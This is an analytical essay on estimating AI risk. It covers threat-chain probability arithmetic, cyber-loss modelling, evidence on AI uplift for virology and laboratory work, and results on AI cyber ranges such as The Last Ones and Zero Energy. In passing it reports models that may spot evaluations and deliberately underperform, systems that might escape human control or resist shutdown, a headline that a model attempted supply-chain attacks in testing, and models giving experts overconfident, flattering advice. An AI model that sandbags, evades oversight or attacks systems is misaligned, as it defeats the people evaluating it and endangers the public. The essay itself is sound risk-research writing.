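Most dangers from AI could probably arise before it matches people at every task, though many forecasts and debates about risk focus on that moment. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even though he probably still had better strategic judgement. It examined about 200 million positions a second, which more than made up for its weaknesses.

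Go programs show how long a basic weakness can last. They surpassed the best human players in 2016 and 2017. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found this tactic by having another program search for flaws. If being superhuman at Go required having no such weaknesses, the program would still not have qualified in 2023, years after programs had surpassed the best human players.

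A weakness is reassuring only if the harm depends on the missing ability and nobody else can supply it. It is therefore more useful to ask about particular abilities, such as whether a system can greatly speed up AI research, break into well-defended networks or keep running after its operators try to shut it down. A system might do any of these and still fail at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs. "Human-level" is still a convenient shorthand, and a system that matched people at everything would deserve great caution. But a warning may be needed much earlier, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows.

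## How a capability profile enters a risk estimate

Estimating how dangerous a system is takes more than a list of what it can and can't do. Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm, a definition that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take from an international standard in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They point out that developers mostly test what their models can do and have little guidance on turning the results into a judgement about risk.

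Capability is only one of several things that determine risk. Another is access, which includes who can use the model, whether they can get past its refusals, and what the running system can reach, such as a company's servers. Someone must also intend the harm, or the system must have a propensity to act harmfully without being asked. Defences affect how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage it does, and the number of users affects the number of attempts. All of these can change while the model's weights stay the same. For example, a software patch can make a hacking skill useless against every computer that installs it.

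### The threat chain

The capability profile affects the estimate mainly through the threat chain. If a harm requires *n* steps, and success at each is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing all of them is

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where each *p* is the chance of success at one step. The numbers in the following example are invented.

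| Who attempts the chain | Chance at each of the five steps | Average | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6% |
| Generalist | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 17% |
| Uneven AI system | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 | 4% |
| The same system, with a person doing the last step | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.7 | 0.90 | 57% |

The AI system has a higher average than the generalist but completes the chain only about a quarter as often. For any given average, the chance of completing the chain is highest when all the steps are equally likely to succeed. A system with a 0.77 chance of success at every step would complete the chain 27% of the time.

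Improvements at the weak step therefore matter far more than improvements elsewhere. If a new version of the system had a 0.99 chance at each of the four strong steps, its chance of completing the chain would rise only from 4.1% to 4.8%. If it instead had a 0.95 chance at the weak step, its chance of completing the chain would rise to 77%. The average chance per step would rise only from 0.77 to 0.95, so an assessor who followed the average could easily miss the nineteenfold increase in the chance of completing the chain.

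A person who supplies the missing skill has nearly the same effect, without a new model. How much uplift the system gives depends on who that person is. With the system, the generalist's chance slightly more than triples, from 17% to 57%. The specialist in the table is weak at the last step, so their chance with the system is only 16%, though that is 25 times their chance alone. A specialist who was also strong at the last step would reach 73%. These differences don't show up when the system is tested by itself. The estimates assume that people know which steps to leave to the system, which the consultants in the 2023 experiment with GPT-4 often didn't.

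### Other routes, retries and dependent steps

Few real attacks are as rigid as this example, because an attacker who has trouble with one step may find another way around it. Suppose a second method for the last step has an independent 50% chance of working, and the attacker can try both. The chance that at least one works is 0.05 + 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, which raises the chance of completing the chain from 4% to 43%. A weakness therefore offers real protection only if every route to the harm requires the missing skill.

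Retries can have a similar effect. Making 14 independent attempts at the last step would raise its chance of success from 5% to 51%, provided that failures have only minor consequences, are easy to recognise and don't all have the same cause.

Steps are also often dependent. Multiplying still works, but each probability has to be the chance of success *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. Suppose half of all targets are poorly defended, and an attacker has a 0.95 chance of success at each of five steps against them. The other half are well defended, and the chance at each step is 0.45. The average chance at any step is 0.7, as it was for the generalist. But an attacker who gets through the first step is probably facing a poorly defended target, so the chance at the second is 0.79. Over all targets, attackers complete the chain 40% of the time, compared with 17% if the steps were independent.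 Dependence can also reduce the danger, for example when an early step sets off an alarm that makes later steps harder.

### From benchmark scores to losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this approach to estimate the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculated

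expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Because the factors multiply, modest changes add up quickly. If AI raised each of the four by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double.

Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success using a threat chain. They took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 things attackers try to achieve, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. They included a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They used past incidents to estimate a baseline for attackers without useful AI, then asked how the figures would change as AI improved. Experts estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. Considering only the previous step works if an attacker must complete all the earlier steps to reach it, but attackers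 sometimes take steps in a different order.

Murray and colleagues measured AI's abilities with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, which for Cybench meant how long the fastest human team had taken. They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that could do every task up to a certain point in the ranking, and to estimate how well attackers would do with its help. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their estimates.

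A simulation combined the experts' answers. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure. Using one expert's answers at a time preserved the links between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects many more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

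The method takes a lot of experts' time. One scenario required each expert to give 50 sets of estimates in each round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts. They compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

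The best AI of October 2025 could do 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. With this AI, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause across all the scenarios, so AI seemed to help attackers both to make more attempts and to succeed more often. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks.

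The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected losses fell. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which reduced the average loss even where their best guesses barely changed. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

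The human experts' uncertainty grew with the assumed ability of the AI. Nobody had observed a system that could do all the tasks, so the experts had to guess what completing them all would mean for real crime. They disagreed more about the hardest tasks when estimating the number of attackers or the damage, but not when estimating the chance of success at a step. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

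This uncertainty also raises the expected loss. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with the mean

*μ* = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6,

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If an attack will most likely cost its victim $2 million, but could cost anything from $1 million to $30 million, the mean is $6.5 million. An expert who becomes less sure about the worst case can therefore raise the estimate without changing the most likely value.

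Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's abilities, without refusals or other safeguards, and did not model how defenders might respond. They also treated each step as a complete success or failure, although a clumsy break-in can succeed and still leave traces that help investigators. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that numerical risk scores can give a false sense of precision.

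Ranking tasks by difficulty is a particular problem when a system's abilities are uneven. A real model may solve a problem that took the best human team hours and fail at one that took them minutes, so imagining a system that can do every task up to a given difficulty brings back part of the single-expert analogy. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use an approximation to place such a model in the ranking. Scoring the skills needed at each step separately would be better, but would require more benchmarks and many more expert estimates. The method still has an advantage over a general claim that AI is or isn't dangerous, because someone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they think is wrong.

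### Why tests give a lower bound

Passing a well-designed test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows only that it didn't do the task under those conditions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also affect the result, and so can the surrounding software, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and could deliberately underperform.

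Chance adds to the problem. If a model fails at all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level is

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If this were the weak step in the invented chain, the chance of completing the chain could be from zero to 21%. A hundred failures would reduce the upper limit for the step to 3%, but a hundred attempts at a task that takes days may be too expensive. Murray and colleagues defined a system's level by the hardest task it could do in a single attempt, so their method may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

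This lower bound applies only to the tested task. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says of a model that passes the bar exam, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." A test can therefore underestimate how well a model does the tested task and still overestimate how useful the model would be to a criminal.

Developers can add a safety margin to the estimate as a precaution. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that covers incomplete testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Developers' own frameworks often have no such margin. Applying the same margin to every score would work poorly. In the invented chain, even perfect performance at the four strong steps would raise the chance of completing the chain only to 5%, so nearly all the effort should go into measuring performance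 at the weakest step.

### Is an uneven system safer?

Morris and colleagues set out two hypotheses about how jaggedness affects safety. An uneven system might be more dangerous because it has great ability in one field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend, and worry that such a system could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But an uneven system might also be less dangerous because it would need people to fill the gaps, making it less able than a well-rounded system to carry out a long plan by itself and escape human control.

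Both hypotheses can be true of the same system because they concern different kinds of harm. A system has to succeed at every necessary step to carry out a harmful plan, but one failure may be enough to cause an accident. Suppose the five steps in the table were part of a legitimate job in which any mistake caused an accident. The generalist would have an accident 83% of the time and the uneven system 96% of the time, so the weakness that makes the uneven system worse at completing a harmful plan also makes it more dangerous to rely on.

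The second hypothesis also depends on who fills the gaps. Someone hired online for one small task may not know what it is for, and so have no reason to refuse. Another AI system with different weaknesses could also fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues present no measurements to support either hypothesis and call for research on how jaggedness relates to actual harm.

They do suggest that an increase in a model's *lowest* scores may be a warning sign that it is becoming able to carry out complex plans, because planning a biological attack or a serious hack requires several abilities together. This fits the arithmetic of the threat chain if the scores measure abilities the plan requires, not unrelated ones such as counting coffee mugs.

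Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that as models improve, harm from incompetence, such as false information, may decline, while harm from people who attack or misuse the models may persist or increase. They had six models rate 609 tasks in computer occupations from 0 to 5, both for the risk that AI adds when an expert uses it and for the time or money it saves. Average risk varied more between occupations (1.50 to 4.16) than average savings did (2.70 to 4.13). Information security was among the riskiest fields.

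These ratings are good evidence that the same model can be much riskier in one job than in another, if models can be trusted to judge this. Six human experts checked a subset of the ratings and mostly agreed with them. The ratings are much weaker evidence about the future, because they describe models at one point in time. Chawla and colleagues infer the trend partly from security problems and misuse being more common among the riskier tasks.

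### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that talk of "superintelligence" has confused the debate. They divide intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), where power is roughly the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect people and organisations to keep most control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI. On this view, the danger depends less on how capable a system is than on what people allow it to do.

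Timothy Lee made a related argument in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thought chess had misled people about AI. A chess program has complete information and fixed rules, so more computing power lets it look further ahead. Most important problems also require knowledge, much of which exists only in the heads and private files of people who have no reason to share it with a hostile AI. New inventions also require trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. An AI system that wanted to build a weapon would need years of experiments and many human helpers, who would want to know the purpose of their work. Lee therefore expected many AI systems with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world.

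Lee suspected that on many tasks AI would level off near human performance once it had learned what people know, but models have since solved open problems in mathematics. He also expected separate systems for separate fields, whereas one model now covers most published knowledge. His point about experiments holds up better, because a new weapon, unlike a proof, can't be checked on a computer.

Lee put this objection to Nick Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that don't depend on precise measurements, much as Lego bricks fit together without adjustment. This might reduce the number of experiments, but someone would still have to test whether the parts fit. A reader countered that programs have also mastered games with hidden information, such as StarCraft, by trial and error. But those programs learned in simulations, where a failed attempt takes little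 time and harms nobody. How far Lee's objection applies to a particular weapon depends on how accurately a computer can simulate it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, agrees that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that safety-critical industries adopt new technology slowly, but maintains that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to concluding that the technology is normal because its effects arrive gradually, and rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. A slow change can be hard to reverse, so how fast AI spreads doesn't settle whether people will stay in control.

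*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's remarks in an interview as describing a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would still be formally in charge, but if they nearly always followed the AI's advice and had no other way to judge it, much of the power would in practice have passed to the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that access should be a separate part of any risk estimate, and access is often easier to restrict than capability. But access depends partly on capability. People give a system more authority because it has become more capable, and a system that is good at hacking or persuasion may obtain access that nobody meant to give it. If companies widen their agents' permissions each time the agents improve, an estimate that combines future capabilities with current permissions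 will be too low.

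## Biological risk: broad knowledge and laboratory skill

Making a biological weapon takes both knowledge and laboratory skill. Models cover more published biology than any one specialist, but they can't physically do laboratory work, and much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge. Money and scientific training don't guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. The risk from a model therefore depends on how far the information it provides can make up for its user's lack of laboratory skill.

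### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical judgement that ordinary exams miss. Its 322 questions are about problems in experiments, and many include an image. The 36 experts who took it answered only questions in areas where they had experience. They could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues, and averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities. By the spring of 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

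The scoring is strict, which helps explain why people averaged only 22% on questions about their own work. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, gets a question with *k* statements right with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. If every question had six statements, the scores would imply the following accuracy on single statements.

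| Who answered | Score on the test | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 1.6% | 50% |
| Experts | 22% | 78% |
| Novices using 2025 models | 28% | 81% |
| o3 alone (2025) | 43.8% | 87% |
| Best model alone (spring 2026) | 61% | 92% |

On this simplified calculation, experts are right about most statements in their field. The best model still has a large lead, making about a third as many mistakes as they do. But an expert wrote each question and chose which details to include. A novice at the bench may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may leave the detail that explains it out of their question.

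The novices in the table took part in a larger study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave eight sets of computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The AI group outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though this may be partly because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the virology test, a novice who copied o3's answers would have scored well above 28%.

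The UK AI Security Institute has also compared models with PhD-level experts on practical help. It reported that experts averaged 44% on its questions about fixing failed biology experiments, while the best models scored about 83% by late 2025. In mid-2025, models also beat experts for the first time on questions that included photographs of laboratory work.

The institute also asked people without expertise to write plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The corresponding ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the share. Graders judged feasibility from the written plans, and the institute tested only some of the plans in a laboratory.

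### From test scores to a forecast

Before o3's score was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put it at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, then found that o3 had done it by April 2025.

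The 1.5% estimate was conditional on a model passing in early 2026, years before most of the experts expected it. Part of the increase may therefore reflect what such rapid progress would imply about AI in general, rather than about help with virology, so it doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%.

The forecast also depends on how likely a high test score is to reflect real ability. In another scenario, AI had actually enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly below the figure for a high test score. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and a model with a high score might also help skilled people. Still, the experts seem to have treated the score as about as worrying as the ability itself. If they had thought that a high score had only a one-in-four chance of reflecting this ability, and that the risk would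 otherwise stay at 0.3%, they would have forecast 0.25 × 1.25% + 0.75 × 0.3%, or about 0.5%.

In the influenza scenario, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies kept their leading models' weights private and protected those models against jailbreaks, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, these safeguards together brought the risk close to the baseline. The 0.4% forecast assumes all of them, so it is too optimistic for a world in which anyone can download a capable model and remove its refusals.

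### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on how test scores relate to practical ability comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and goals for five tasks, but no instructions for reaching them. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelling the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

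Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, and the AI group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

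Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with a modest decrease, no change or a substantial increase. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

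If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The steps were not independent, since a person who succeeds at one laboratory task is more likely to succeed at the next. Multiplying the average uplift across the steps of a threat chain can therefore overstate the uplift for the whole chain.

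The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before seeing it. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices by the widest margin, predicting 30% and 40%. They had perhaps forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

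The surprise had a limited effect on estimates of danger. Among the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' question again, the median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question counted outbreaks from laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised the forecast to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in novices' success would roughly double their original estimate of the risk, because an outbreak requires much more than the laboratory tasks in the trial.

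### What the trial can rule out

The trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but only four of 77 people did. Such a low count would be practically impossible if the true rate were about 40%. It is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%.

The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that change. Such an increase would matter if many novices were trying.

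A real attempt could also be harder or easier than the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the virus they made was harmless. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, get more practice with AI or find an experienced helper. The participants with AI had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better on the cell task, the only one with enough successes to check. In the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The institute has not published enough detail to explain the difference, and in either case people who were already doing well may have used AI differently.

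Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little. One explanation is that a chatbot can't teach through text what people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits this view. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. To investigate this, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026).

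They focused on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

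If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more capable in other ways. It also covers only one task in the sequence. Still, it shows that laboratory failures aren't always caused by poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

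No newer trial of comparable size has reported results. Active Site planned a follow-up for late 2026, according to Hindustan Times. One of the first trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), wants such trials about every six months, with benchmarks to fill the gaps between them. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new leading models while it was under way, so the models in any such trial will be out of date by the time the results appear.

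### Help for experts

Trained biologists already have many of the hands-on skills that the novice participants lacked. They can also ask a model more precise questions and are more likely to recognise a wrong answer. Early evidence suggested that they might gain more from a model than novices do. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on written plans in 2024, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for people with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

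Newer models give experts clearer benefits. In Anthropic's tests on a written task about reconstructing a virus, specialists using Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly twice as well as those with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus also helped PhD-level experts work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments. But every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models were overconfident and tended to elaborate on an expert's unworkable idea instead of advising against it. One evaluator said Mythos suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". Expertise evidently doesn't protect people from all bad advice, particularly when the advice matches what they already wanted to try.

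Anthropic uses separate thresholds for these risks. CB-1 concerns substantial help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the model providing the kind of help that CB-1 now covers. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year.

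The novice trial included Opus 4 and found no large benefit, so the safeguards may have come earlier than necessary. Early filters have a downside, because they also block legitimate scientific questions. But filters take months to build and improve, so a company that waits for a trial to find large uplift may not have them ready in time. METR published this argument for developing filters in advance.

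In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model can save a skilled team a lot of time on known methods without supplying the scientific judgement needed to create something new. The errors in the experts' plans suggest that this judgement was still weak. This conclusion applies to the June models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones.

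Nobody has published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts, though they are probably the first people AI could bring within reach of a serious attack. Such a trial would be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define in advance. A trial realistic enough to settle the question could also break the law. According to Hindustan Times, making the components of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers will therefore have to rely on written plans and harmless substitutes, both of which leave out some of the steps needed for an attack.

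### Which links breadth strengthens

Broad knowledge helps most with the parts of the chain that consist of reading, planning and diagnosis. A model can explain an unfamiliar field, combine findings from several specialities and suggest why an experiment failed. The evidence of uplift on these tasks is strong for both novices and experts.

The evidence is much weaker for physical work. In the trial, AI helped people start tasks and get further with them, but the benefit had mostly disappeared by the end of the core sequence. No published study has tested whether AI helps anyone produce a biological agent in large quantities.

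Physical work may also be a smaller obstacle than it appears. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. In the trial, more than half of the novices *without* AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Completing the whole core sequence was much harder, so the argument is stronger for single skills than for a complete project.

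An attacker could also have another person or a machine do the physical work. NTI's *Risky Business* describes automated laboratories and "cloud labs", which carry out experiments to order, as removing the need for years of hands-on training. If a user can send a model's plan straight to such a laboratory, the user's lack of laboratory skill no longer offers any protection. The laboratory then needs to check orders before accepting them, because there may be no technician at the bench to notice a dangerous one.

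## Cyber risk and unauthorised action by many agents

Cyberattacks are digital and need no laboratory, so an AI system's lack of hands-on skill hardly matters. Its copies, speed and endurance matter a great deal, because a failed attempt usually sets the attacker back little and success is often easy to check. A stolen password, for example, either works or doesn't. Cheap copies also raise the number of attempts, one of the factors in the loss estimates by Murray and colleagues, even if each attempt is no better than before.

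### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the hacking tasks a model could complete alone grew from under ten minutes of expert time in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. By the spring of 2026 its standard tasks were too short to measure the best models. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

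These tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or "cyber range". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

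Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the difference on The Last Ones. The result on the second cyber range makes a real improvement more likely. A small improvement at each step would have been enough to produce the difference on The Last Ones. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

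The range was easier than many real targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

### What a 30% success rate means

At a 30% success rate, an attacker who can keep trying needs only 3.3 attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. For an attacker whom defenders catch at the first failure, the chance stays at 30%. Most attackers are somewhere in between. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, the chance of eventually succeeding is

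*P* = *p*/(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | *p* = 5% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| 20% | 21% | 68% | 88% |
| 50% | 10% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Even a model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will probably get in if defenders rarely notice failures, but the attacker needs a reliable model if they always notice. The Last Ones had no defenders, so AISI's results can be used to estimate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not *d*, the chance that defenders notice a failure.

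The consequences of failure also depend on what the attacker wants. A criminal who will extort any company can move on to another after losing access to one, but a spy who needs one particular network may have alerted its owners and lost the opportunity. The 30% figure also comes from a single network, and the model may never get into some others, however many copies try.

### Harder targets and the "Critical" level

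GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can qualify by independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws across hardened systems, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This definition describes tasks instead of a grade of hacker, so it avoids the single-expert analogy, but it covers only capability.

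Outside testers were somewhat more cautious. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Progress was again uneven. Astra was much better at breaking in than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored almost the same on avoiding detection (52% versus 51%).

On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no attack route planted by its builders. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, which makes a true success rate below 78% unlikely. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

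*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost an attacker less than $17,000. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 42.6 hours and $429. A person would have to sleep during an attack that long or hand over to a colleague.

Zero Energy still differed from a well-run company network. It had automated protection but no security team, AISI had switched off some defences for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for this network, since better software, a larger budget or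 human guidance might have produced faster solutions, but the results are not a floor for networks that people are monitoring.

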